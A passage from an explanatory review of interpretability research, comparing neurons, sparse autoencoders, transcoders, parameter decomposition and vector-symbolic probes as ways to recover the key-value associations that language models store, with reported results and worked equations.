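Labels such as "Texas" are a gain only if the model's own neurons would be harder to label. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, gave neurons the tests that researchers normally use for learned dictionaries. They covered Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2 and Pythia 70M, using public autoencoders and, for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, public transcoders. They also tested layers with random weights, and a version of each layer that keeps only the ten most active neurons for each token. The results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B were:

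| Measure | Autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of units ever active | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Variance of the output explained | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Simple concept split over several units (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Classifier recognises a concept from the units | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
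| Description predicts when a unit is active | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Other attributes stay the same after an edit | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | – |
| Edited attribute changes | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | – |
| Misleading cue separated from the real one | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that learned units have little advantage over neurons, but several rows of the table are not useful for comparing the two. Neurons explain all the variance by definition, even with random weights. Edits changed the chosen attribute in at most about 1% of cases, so we would expect the other attributes to stay the same. The last measure tests whether units can separate, for example, gender from profession, but the researchers call it highly unstable.

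The description scores are more informative. Neurons scored only 0.03 above random weights, while the transcoder scored 0.11 above. Keeping only the ten most active neurons closed most of the gap between neurons and the transcoder, probably because strong activations are easier to describe. But those ten neurons explained only 16% of the variance in the output, compared with 64% for the transcoder.

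Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off in layer 16. Descriptions scored 0.751 for all neurons, 0.807 for the ten most active and 0.817 for the autoencoder, compared with 0.656 for random weights. The ten neurons explained 24% of the variance and the autoencoder 59%. The published margins of error for the description scores are about ±0.25 in both models, much larger than these gaps, although the autoencoders consistently scored slightly higher.

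We therefore can't read a layer's output as a sum of its ten strongest pairs, because they leave 76–84% of the variance unexplained. The share was the same when Ye and colleagues took the length of the neurons' output vectors into account in choosing the ten, so ignoring length doesn't explain the gap. The rest of the output comes from many weaker activations among the 9,216 neurons in each layer of Gemma 2 2B.

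One of the researchers also took 50 random units of each type from Gemma 2 2B and read the ten texts that activated each unit most, without knowing its type. Only 14 of the 50 neurons had a clear pattern, compared with 15 autoencoder latents and 27 transcoder units. Annotators in the earlier Wikipedia study found a pattern in every neuron, but they read 25 texts per neuron and counted a pattern if just three texts shared it. The transcoder's lead came mostly from shallow patterns, such as a particular word. It had 11 units for broader concepts, compared with 8 or 9 for the other types.

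### Small sets of neurons can carry an answer

Much of a layer's output may not affect the next token, so explaining the layer's variance does not necessarily explain the model's answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that preserves a model's choice between a singular and a plural verb, as in "The parents are". They ranked neurons by estimated effect, kept the highest-ranked, and fixed the rest at their average activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference. It took about as many autoencoder latents to do the same.

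Neurons did worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of a layer's output, which have no special meaning, instead of the activations inside the layer. Arora and colleagues needed sets about 100 times larger when they used those coordinates. A better ranking method closed the remaining gap. It treats each nonlinear step as linear for the prompt in question and multiplies a neuron's activation by its effect on the answer.

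The researchers also traced the steps from Dallas to Austin in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into the same kinds of groups as in Claude. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the Texas neurons made the model answer with capitals of other states.

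The descriptions of these neurons don't look like stored pairs. Of the two neurons in the Dallas group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three neurons that promote "Austin" is described as responding to words ending in "un". Another neuron, active on the word "is" in texts about state capitals, could switch the answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions, so it belongs to the relation rather than to any one fact. A small set of neurons can therefore account for an answer even if none of them stores the association. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete set still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

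### Units that copy neurons and units that do not

If transcoders find the pairs behind such mixtures, most of their units should differ from neurons. Ye and colleagues compared output vectors in Gemma 2 2B and found that only 3.2% of the transcoder's 16,384 units had a close counterpart among the neurons, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For 66%, the best match was below 0.3. Units without a counterpart often represented recognisable concepts, but Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated concepts that neurons mix or learned units that the layer doesn't use.

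Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found many more counterparts, partly by treating each gated neuron as two units. When the activation is large, the nonlinear function *f* in a gated neuron passes its input on almost unchanged, and the activation is approximately

$$(g_i\cdot x)(k_i\cdot x)=\tfrac14\Bigl[\bigl((k_i+g_i)\cdot x\bigr)^2-\bigl((k_i-g_i)\cdot x\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

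The neuron adds its output vector when the input lies along $k_i+g_i$ and subtracts it when the input lies along $k_i-g_i$. It therefore has two keys, whose values point in opposite directions. The search by Ye and colleagues, as they describe it, would miss a transcoder unit that copies the negative side, where the neuron subtracts its vector.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder unit a neuron feature if both its vectors match those of one neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features made up 6% of the transcoder's units in the 1B model and 37% in the 27B model. They accounted for 58% and 83% of activations, because they were active more than ten times as often as other units. They were rare in early layers. Ye and colleagues found only a small share of such units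 in a middle layer, using a stricter threshold, but this is compatible with a high share of activations.

Three tests suggest that the other units correspond less closely to anything in the layer. One compares the transcoder's Jacobian, a table of how small changes in each input affect each output, with the layer's, because links between keys and values should appear there. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two tables had a similarity of only about 0.3. Neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while the other units scored about 0.05. The test favours neurons, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, but units that correctly combined several neurons should also have scored well. The transcoder can evidently reproduce the layer's outputs without reproducing most of the links that generate them.

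Another test is to train a second transcoder from different random starting values and check whether it finds the same units. With 32,000 units, about 9,800 had a match in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million units, only 22,000 had a match, and they made up 14% of activations. The layer has 20,480 neuron sides, so making the transcoder 32 times wider revealed few new reproducible units.

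The third test compared units with their random starting vectors. In TopK transcoders, neuron features had turned almost completely away from their starting directions, but the other units had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs. This difference depends on the method, because in a JumpReLU transcoder most active units of both kinds had moved far from their starting vectors.

This dependence on the starting point also weakens the case for neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the units at neuron directions, training reached the same loss faster, and 92% of units ended with an input vector fairly close to a neuron's, up from 11%. If different starting points lead to equally accurate transcoders with different units, the layer's outputs alone don't determine which pairs are right. The same problem arose with a single matrix, where many sets of pairs gave exactly the same sum.

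Neurons also did well as a sparse replacement for the layer. The model predicted the next token badly when only the most active neurons were kept, but training one linear map to correct their summed output brought its predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did. The transcoders still reproduced the layer's output more accurately, so some of what they learn appears to have little effect on predictions. However, the linear map is also learned, and nobody can read it as a list of pairs.

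Learned units recognise narrow patterns better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and chose the unit that best detected each one. For 76% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder unit contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. This matters for facts because keys for people often combine a first name and a surname. In another example, three neurons in one layer helped the model translate the Russian word for "red", but each also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder had units that responded only to "red", built from mixtures of two to four neurons.

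These examples show that a transcoder can separate patterns that single neurons mix. They don't show that the model treats each phrase as a unit, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far it does. A learned unit is therefore most trustworthy if it reappears in another training run, matches the layer's local links, and changes the original model's answer as its label predicts. In the TopK transcoders tested, most learned units don't reappear in another run. Cross-layer transcoders require further caution. In preliminary results from two models, the more a unit wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. A unit that writes to later layers can also directly supply a result that the original model reaches through an intermediate step.

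### A layer whose pairs are known

We could settle this question for a layer whose pairs we already knew. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model for this purpose and trained it on simple children's stories. It has five layers and a residual stream with 256 entries. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the layer's output for each token. The model's neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Descriptions of them predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One neuron responds to loud noises, and another to the lesson at the end of a story.

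The researchers trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with the correct number of units and active units. For every neuron, they then looked for the learned vector closest to its true value, and for the transcoder also the one closest to its true key:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Similarity to true values | Similarity to true keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 | 0.564 |
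| Autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 | – |

The transcoder also did better with other sparsity limits and two other designs. This is strong evidence that learning from both sides of a layer helps, because the setup favored the autoencoder. Each output was exactly a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list, as the method assumes, and the autoencoder received that output directly.

Even so, the transcoder recovered the pairs only roughly. A cosine similarity of 0.71 means about half of a vector's squared length lies along the true direction, and the keys matched less closely. For comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24. Korznikov and colleagues also matched keys and values separately, so one unit could be the closest match for a neuron's key and another for its value. The figures therefore don't measure how many complete pairs the transcoder found.

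In this model, reading the neurons directly would have given every pair exactly, so the experiment shows only that transcoders recover pairs better than autoencoders do, not that they improve on neurons. Ordinary layers are harder to read because they have too few neurons for each pattern to have its own. To imitate this, the researchers trained a layer with 1,024 ordinary neurons to reproduce the sparse layer's output. Each original neuron was spread mainly over about 20 of the new ones, and each new neuron drew mainly on about 150 of the originals. One new neuron combined patterns involving body parts, verbs after "they", repeated actions and expressions of time.

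The compressed layer mixes the original pairs, but its weights still carry traces of them. For each new neuron, the researchers averaged the original keys and values, weighting each by how strongly its neuron was associated with the new one. The result had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the new neuron's actual vectors, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the associations. A harder test would be to train a transcoder on the compressed layer and check whether it recovers the 8,192 original pairs, since anyone inspecting an ordinary model starts from mixed neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained their transcoder only on the sparse layer, where the pairs were already separate.

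## Can weight matrices be split into readable components?

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs without copying the links that produce them. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid this problem by splitting the model's own weight matrices into outer products. But different sets of outer products can add up to the same matrix, as in the France and Japan example.

### One matrix, many sums

The clearest case is the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. For any angle θ,

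$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=aa^{\top}+bb^{\top},\qquad a=(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta),\quad b=(-\sin\theta,\ \cos\theta)$$

At 0 degrees, one component copies the first coordinate and the other copies the second. At 45 degrees, the components copy the two diagonals:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

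The matrix doesn't determine the number of components either. We can also get the same matrix from three directions 120 degrees apart, by adding up their outer products and multiplying the sum by two thirds.

Any method therefore needs further constraints, and different constraints can give different components. One possible constraint is to prefer splits in which each input uses few components. In the first France and Japan matrix, where the keys were orthogonal, the key for France uses only the Paris component, because the Tokyo component returns zero. If we split the same matrix into its columns instead, each country's key uses both components, so this constraint selects the split into the pairs we stored.

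With the overlapping keys, it selects something slightly different. The key for France retrieved (1, 0.28, 1.28), which is Paris plus some Tokyo. In the only split where each country needs one component and the other contributes nothing, the component for France is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.28\\1.28\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.83&0.63\end{pmatrix}$$

The component for France has a value that includes the crosstalk and a key orthogonal to Japan's. It correctly describes what the matrix does with France, but it isn't the key-value pair we stored.

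### Components that survive an adversary

The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* looked for components that each covered the whole model, which took a great deal of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaced them with outer products inside individual matrices and tested these by removing random selections. At Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added removals chosen to do as much damage as possible, and called the result adversarial parameter decomposition. They write each matrix as

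$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{C}v_ck_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

where Δ is whatever the components leave out. The number of components *C* can exceed the rank of the matrix, so the method can represent more pairs than there are orthogonal directions. A second network, trained at the same time, estimates each component's causal importance $g_c$ for each token, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs it). The researchers then run the model with

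$$W'=\sum_{c=1}^{C}m_c\,v_ck_c^{\top}+m_\Delta\Delta,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1,\quad 0\le m_\Delta\le 1$$

Training aims to meet four requirements:

- The components add up to the original weights, with Δ as small as possible.
- Each input needs few components.
- The model's predictions stay the same whichever unneeded components we remove, wholly or partly.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

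The third requirement rules out lookup tables. Suppose the input to the identity matrix is always one of the five pentagon directions from the earlier example. We could give each direction its own component, $d_id_i^{\top}$, and add a remainder of −1.5 times the identity to correct the sum. Each input would then need only its own component. For example, component 1 alone maps $d_1=(1,0)$ to (1, 0). But turning on component 2 as well changes the output to (1.10, 0.29), and turning on all five changes it to (2.5, 0). The split therefore fails the third requirement, even though it adds up correctly and uses one component per input.

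Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) show in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that the full decomposition of a toy network of this kind represents the identity matrix with two components that every input needs. They point out that only the sum of the two is meaningful. The constraints therefore don't remove the ambiguity when a single operation needs several outer products.

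A single outer product can also hold more than one association. For example, $v_{\text{Paris}}(k_{\text{Louvre}}+k_{\text{Eiffel Tower}})^{\top}$ contains two pairs with the same value. To encourage separating such pairs, Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that grows faster than a component's frequency of use. A component needed at *n* positions in a batch adds about *n* log₂(1 + *n*) to the penalty. One component needed at 100 positions adds 666, whereas two components, each needed at 50 positions, add 567 in total.

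### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embeddings. Of the 38,912 components, about 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. With all components on and Δ removed, the model's prediction loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72. With just the needed components, it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached losses in that range after 8–12% of its training, so the components classed as unneeded do contribute to its predictions.

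The decomposition also withstands only a limited search for components whose removal damages the model's predictions. After 20 search steps, the predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) of 0.83, but this rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance is desirable, because an adversary can change the output by combining small amounts of interference (crosstalk) from many unused components. They don't know how much resistance is enough.

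They also compared the method with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward layers at once. For the same number of active parts, the decomposition preserved the model's predictions better under three ways of counting parts. But they had trained the decomposition to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to imitate each layer separately. When both methods had the same training objectives, the decomposition was no longer clearly better, although it did better when tested on an objective it had not been trained for.

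Its advantage over transcoders was clearer for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides broad units into narrower ones. When the researchers varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all their units at both sizes tested, 4,000 and 32,000. The method's list of components therefore depends less on how many the researchers make available. But the test counted a component as in use only if it was active at least once per million tokens, so it left out any components for rarer facts.

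To test whether a person can edit a component by hand, Bushnaq and colleagues chose one active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They kept its key and replaced its value with the direction that promotes "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small corrections to the same matrix, to do the same thing. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less.

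The researchers say they picked a favourable case. The edited component was also one of six in the matrix that responded specifically to emoticons. The edit confirms that the key selects the intended contexts, but it doesn't test the component's original value, because the researchers replaced that value with one strong enough to change the answer.

### Using activation features to choose the components

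Activations can provide another constraint, because they show which features are present when the model uses a component. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) defines two kinds of connection between components and features. A component writes to a feature if removing the component changes how active the feature is. It reads a feature if removing the feature changes whether the model uses the component. With 36,864 components and as many features, there would be about 1.4 billion pairs to test at every training step.

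Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, therefore assigns one feature to each component in advance. A sparse autoencoder turns the residual stream *r* into latent values $z_c(r)$, and each latent also switches one component on or off. For a matrix *W* with input *x*, the components produce

$$\hat y=\sum_{c:\,z_c(r)>0}(k_c\cdot x)\,v_c$$

Training minimises the error in reconstructing *r* from the latents and the error between $\hat y$ and the matrix's true output *Wx*. Since *Wx* is available at the matrix itself, the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the model. The latent determines whether a component is on, and the component's key determines how strongly it acts, whereas a transcoder uses the same vector for both.

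Cao and colleagues do not require the components to add up to *W* or to keep working when arbitrary ones are removed. When they added these requirements to a transcoder, most of its scores fell, and the effects on adversarial decomposition were mixed. They still think training for removal could make components easier to edit independently. Without these requirements, the components approximate the matrix's outputs rather than divide up its weights, so the method is closer to a transcoder than to earlier decompositions.

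The researchers tested one matrix in each of three models. In the first test, a language model was given five texts, four that activated a component and one that did not, and had to pick out the one that did not. In the second, the researchers subtracted from the matrix the components that most affected a chosen feature, then measured how much of the resulting change across all features was in the chosen one.

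| Measure | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd text identified (chance is 0.20) | Activation-supported | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| | Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| | Adversarial | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Share of change on the chosen feature | Activation-supported | 4.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| | Transcoder | 4.9% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| | Adversarial | 1.7% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
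| The same share, relative to a random edit | Activation-supported | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| | Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| | Adversarial | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The new method's components are much easier to interpret than those from adversarial decomposition. Part of the gap in GPT-2 small comes from the threshold for counting a component as active. When Cao and colleagues ignored causal importances of 0.1 or less, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done, the adversarial method's score rose to 0.53 in that model but stayed close to chance in the larger ones.

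The matrices were the first feed-forward matrix of the earliest layer in GPT-2 small, the second feed-forward matrix of a middle layer in Gemma, and an attention output matrix in Qwen. Because both the model and the type of matrix vary, we can't tell whether differences between the columns come from one or the other.

The editing results are less impressive than the comparison with random edits suggests. Even in Qwen, about 95% of the change fell on features other than the chosen one. The measurement also covered only tokens where the chosen feature was active, but subtracting a component from the matrix affects every input that matches its key, including inputs for which the latent would have switched the component off. Side effects on other text could therefore be larger than these figures show.

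### Groups, operations and single associations

Many components perform general operations. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed needed one attention component at 97% of positions and another at nearly 100%, and together the two appear to direct attention to the most recent tokens. When Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, they found a component for tokens that follow a name, but not the more specific one they might have expected for tokens that follow "John".

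Other components represent groups of related items. In one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, a component active in contexts that mention NBC, ABC or Fox had its strongest link to a component for news in general. Cao and colleagues rank such links by multiplying a measure of how strongly the first component acts when the second is in use by a measure of how well the first component's output vector matches the second's input vector. This ranking can reveal associations without a list of candidates, but the link in this example runs from several organisations to a topic.

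A cruder way to split a matrix separates shared abilities from memorised material. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) orders directions in weight space by curvature, meaning how sharply the average loss rises when the weights move along them. Curvature is high for directions that many texts use and low for those that matter to only a few. Arithmetic relied on components more like those used for memorised sequences, while logical reasoning relied on components more like those used for other text. The method separates types of material but does not separate individual facts, and the paper cautions that directions few texts use may also hold precise, sophisticated structure.

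The number of components is another reason to expect components to hold groups of associations. According to the capacity formula for random pairs, a square matrix with as many entries as one feed-forward matrix of the 67-million-parameter model could hold about 100,000 pairs, ten times the number of components in use in the whole model. We don't know how many associations the model stores, but if it is near capacity, most of them can't have a component of their own.

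Direct evidence about single facts is thin. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied stochastic decomposition to GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active components. In the first feed-forward layer, only the Bryant sentence used two of them, at "obe" and "Bryant", and only the Woods sentence used another, at "Woods". To suppress a component with unit-length key *k* and value *v*, they changed the original matrix to

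$$W-(v^{\top}Wk)\,vk^{\top}$$

The number in brackets measures how strongly *W* links the two directions, so the edit removes only a link already in the matrix. The edit made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on a set of 100 other sentences. The model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with Tiger Woods, so the suppressed link worked only one way, as in ROME.

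Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the model stored the facts. But the sentences they print from the comparison set are about other subjects, so these examples don't rule out that the component at "Woods" is part of how the model recognises the golfer. If it is, suppressing it would also affect the model's recall of his nationality and everything else about him. A decomposition trained on two sentences could also reproduce the two answers through a new circuit in the last layer, without recovering the mechanism the original model uses. To discourage this, the researchers replaced only random subsets of the layers at a time.

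Such a narrow decomposition is also ambiguous because, for a single input *x*, the component $(Wx)k^{\top}$ gives the correct output for any key *k* with $k\cdot x=1$, however it responds to other inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey address this by training on ordinary text as well as the text they want to explain. On the chosen text, the components must reproduce the model's output even when an adversary removes the remainder Δ. On ordinary text, Δ stays in place, and a penalty discourages the use of those components.

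One test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 components, some needed for only one of the lines. Removing the components specific to one line erased that line's completion and had almost no effect on other text. When the components were learned without also using ordinary text, removing them caused heavy side effects.

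Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the values of a numpy component and a pandas component, keeping their keys and adjusting the strengths. They did this for one pair in an attention matrix and another in a feed-forward matrix. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in real code. Their predictions on most other tokens barely changed, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. The decomposition was not trained to allow such swaps, so their success is good evidence that the components' keys and values have the roles the method assigns to them.

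This experiment is the closest parameter decomposition has come to causally checking single associations. The researchers consider it an easy case because the sequences are short and memorised word for word, and they expect facts about the world to need more work. They also chose the associations beforehand, so the experiment did not uncover unknown ones.

The chosen text affects how finely the method separates components. For the same two import lines in the four-layer model, the targeted decomposition used 77 components and the full one used 1,708. Components that always act together, with constant strength, on the chosen text can merge into one outer product. A component that seems to hold one association may therefore combine several that would be separated using other text.

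A decomposition that favors few components can also miss copies of an association. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model in which either of two attention layers could copy a number to the output, and the decomposition missed many of the components involved. They looked for missed copies in the larger models by checking whether removing a component did less damage to the full model than to a version containing only the components found. The test gave no sign of missed copies for the import lines, but it gave some preliminary evidence of them when the target was all code in CSS, a language for styling web pages.

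## What do vector-symbolic methods recover?

Vector-symbolic architectures are schemes, with roots in cognitive science, for storing several pairs of symbols in one vector. They start from the pairs, whereas parameter decomposition searches for pairs in a trained matrix. Anyone who knows the symbols' vectors can retrieve each pair by simple arithmetic. Researchers can try to translate a language model's activations into such vectors and read the pairs there, although nobody designed language models to store associations this way.

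### Storing pairs in one vector

If one vector has to store two pairs, Denmark with krone and Mexico with peso, each pair needs its own vector before we add anything. Adding the vectors for the four words directly would give the same sum if Denmark used the peso and Mexico the krone.

In one common scheme, every symbol is a random list of +1s and −1s. Binding two symbols means multiplying their vectors entry by entry, and bundling means adding the results. With *d*, *k*, *m* and *p* for Denmark, krone, Mexico and peso, the stored vector is

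$$s=d\odot k+m\odot p$$

To find Mexico's currency, we multiply *s* by *m* again, which is called unbinding. A vector of +1s and −1s multiplied by itself gives only 1s, so

$$m\odot s=p+m\odot d\odot k$$

The result is the vector for peso plus crosstalk from the Danish pair. The last step, clean-up, compares this noisy vector with a codebook and picks the closest symbol. Eight entries are enough to show it:

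$$\begin{aligned}m&=(1,1,-1,1,-1,-1,1,-1)&\quad p&=(1,-1,-1,1,1,-1,-1,1)\\d&=(1,-1,1,1,1,-1,-1,-1)&\quad k&=(-1,-1,1,1,-1,1,1,-1)\end{aligned}$$

The bundle *s* is (0, 0, 2, 2, −2, 0, −2, 0), and multiplying it by *m* gives (0, 0, −2, 2, 2, 0, −2, 0). The product has an inner product of 8 with peso, 4 with Denmark, 0 with Mexico and −4 with krone, so clean-up returns peso.

Unlike retrieval from Kohonen's matrix, unbinding also works in the other direction, so multiplying *s* by *p* retrieves Mexico. For the same reason, the product doesn't record which member of a pair was the key.

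### How many pairs one vector can hold

The crosstalk follows the same reasoning as for weight matrices. With *D* entries and *N* pairs, the right symbol has a score of about *D*. The other pairs add random noise with a standard deviation of about √(*ND*), both to that score and to the scores of wrong candidates. The right score is therefore

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{ND}}=\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}}$$

noise deviations above zero. Take a vector with 4,096 entries and a codebook of about 3,000 symbols. With 100 pairs, the right symbol scores about 6.4 deviations, while the best of the wrong ones typically reaches about 3.5. Retrieval then fails less than 1% of the time. With 400 pairs, the right symbol scores only about 3.2 deviations, and we can expect a wrong candidate to win in roughly six out of ten attempts.

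With the codebook, one can also list the stored pairs by binding every symbol to every other and comparing each product with *s*. For 3,000 symbols, this gives about 4.5 million combinations, and the best false one will score around 5 standard deviations. With 50 stored pairs, almost all score clearly higher than that. With 100, about a tenth score lower, although querying still works well. Many implementations also keep only the sign of each entry after bundling, which lowers the score of a correct match by about another 20% when there are many pairs.

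These limits are close to those of a matrix with the same number of entries. A 64-by-64 matrix, which also has 4,096 entries, holds roughly 110 pairs according to the formula for a plain sum of outer products.

### Tensor products, holographic vectors and resonators

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations (1990) bind a role, such as "subject of the sentence", to its filler, such as "actor", by taking the outer product of their vectors. The sum of these outer products has the same form as Kohonen's matrix, with roles as keys and fillers as values. Retrieval can be exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The drawback is that the outer product of two vectors with 4,096 entries each has nearly 17 million entries, and binding it to a third vector of the same length multiplies that number by 4,096.

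Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations (1995) avoid this growth by combining two vectors through circular convolution:

$$(a*b)_j=\sum_{i}a_i\,b_{j-i}$$

The index *j* − *i* wraps around at the ends. Each entry of the result is the sum of one wrapped diagonal of the outer product, so the bound vector is as long as the originals and can become part of a larger pair. Entry-by-entry multiplication keeps only the main diagonal. Both operations save space but make retrieval noisier, so they depend on clean-up.

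Clean-up becomes expensive when several bound symbols are unknown. If a vector is the product of three symbols, each from its own codebook of 100, there are a million combinations to try. Resonator networks, which Frady and colleagues introduced in 2020, search for all three at once. They begin with a blend of all candidates as the guess for each symbol. To improve the guess for the first, they unbind the current guesses for the other two and compare what remains with the first codebook:

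$$\hat a\leftarrow\mathrm{sign}\bigl(AA^{\top}(s\odot\hat b\odot\hat c)\bigr)$$

The columns of *A* are the 100 candidates. Multiplying by $A^{\top}$ scores them, and multiplying by *A* blends them in proportion to their scores. The network updates the other guesses in the same way and repeats until they stop changing. One round takes 300 comparisons, while checking every combination would take a million. The network is not guaranteed to settle on the right answer, and it can only find symbols in the codebooks.

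### Translating activations into symbols

These methods all require vectors built from known symbols. In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce such vectors from a language model's activations. They built 114,099 analogies such as "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso" from pairs in 52 domains, including currencies, past tenses and doubled numbers. Their codebook contains a random vector with 4,096 entries for each of the 2,996 words and numbers in these analogies.

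The researchers gave the language model each analogy without its last word. They took the residual stream at the last token from the upper half of the layers, grouped similar layers into five clusters, and added up the cluster averages. They then trained an encoder with 55 to 71 million parameters to turn this sum into the bundle of both pairs. The target therefore included the peso, which did not appear in the text.

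On unseen analogies, the encoder for Llama 3.1 8B predicted 94% of the entries correctly, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the target. These figures overstate the encoder's success, because an encoder given shuffled activations still got 75% of the entries right, with a similarity of 0.50, by producing nearly the same vector every time. This probably happens because two random pairs cancel to zero in half the entries. If the software turns these zeros into −1, three quarters of the entries in every target are −1, and a constant vector of −1s would get exactly those scores.

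For the main test, the researchers reworded the analogies as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". They unbound the encoder's output with concepts from the text, usually Mexico, and counted a concept as present if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.1. Since random vectors of this length typically have a similarity of about 0.016, crosstalk alone would almost never reach that threshold. The table shows how often each method found the right answer:

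| Model | Model's own top token | Vocabulary projection | Autoencoder, top ten latents | Hyperdimensional Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 27% | 30% | 6% | 69% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 37% | 41% | 21% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 47% | 60% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 59% | 75% | 89% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 53% | 71% | 53% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 77% | 60% | 87% |

The probe found no relevant concept in 12% of the texts, compared with 30% for vocabulary projection, the method used earlier to read neurons' output vectors. The probe recovered both concepts in a pair, such as Mexico and the peso, in 76% of texts on average.

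The researchers had to name the sparse autoencoders' latents using the vocabulary, and the ten most active latents were often linked to related words instead of the answer. For "king is to queen as son is to", those words were "man", "girl", "boy" and "gender". The autoencoders matched the probe only when the researchers accepted an answer among the top 100 latents, which raised the autoencoders' average from 46% to 82%.

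But the comparison gives the probe a large advantage. Its encoder learned from examples that included the right answers, whereas the autoencoders learned only to reconstruct activations and the projection needs no training. The researchers also chose which concept to unbind by checking which choice gave the best match with the words in the text or the known answer, and an investigator who didn't know the answer could not make the same choice.

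### Did the model supply the peso?

The most serious problem is that the test reused the training pairs in a new sentence pattern. The training data combined the Mexico-peso pair with many other countries and currencies. If an activation shows that the text mentions Mexico and that the answer is a currency, the encoder could supply the peso from its own weights, which can easily store a few thousand pairs.

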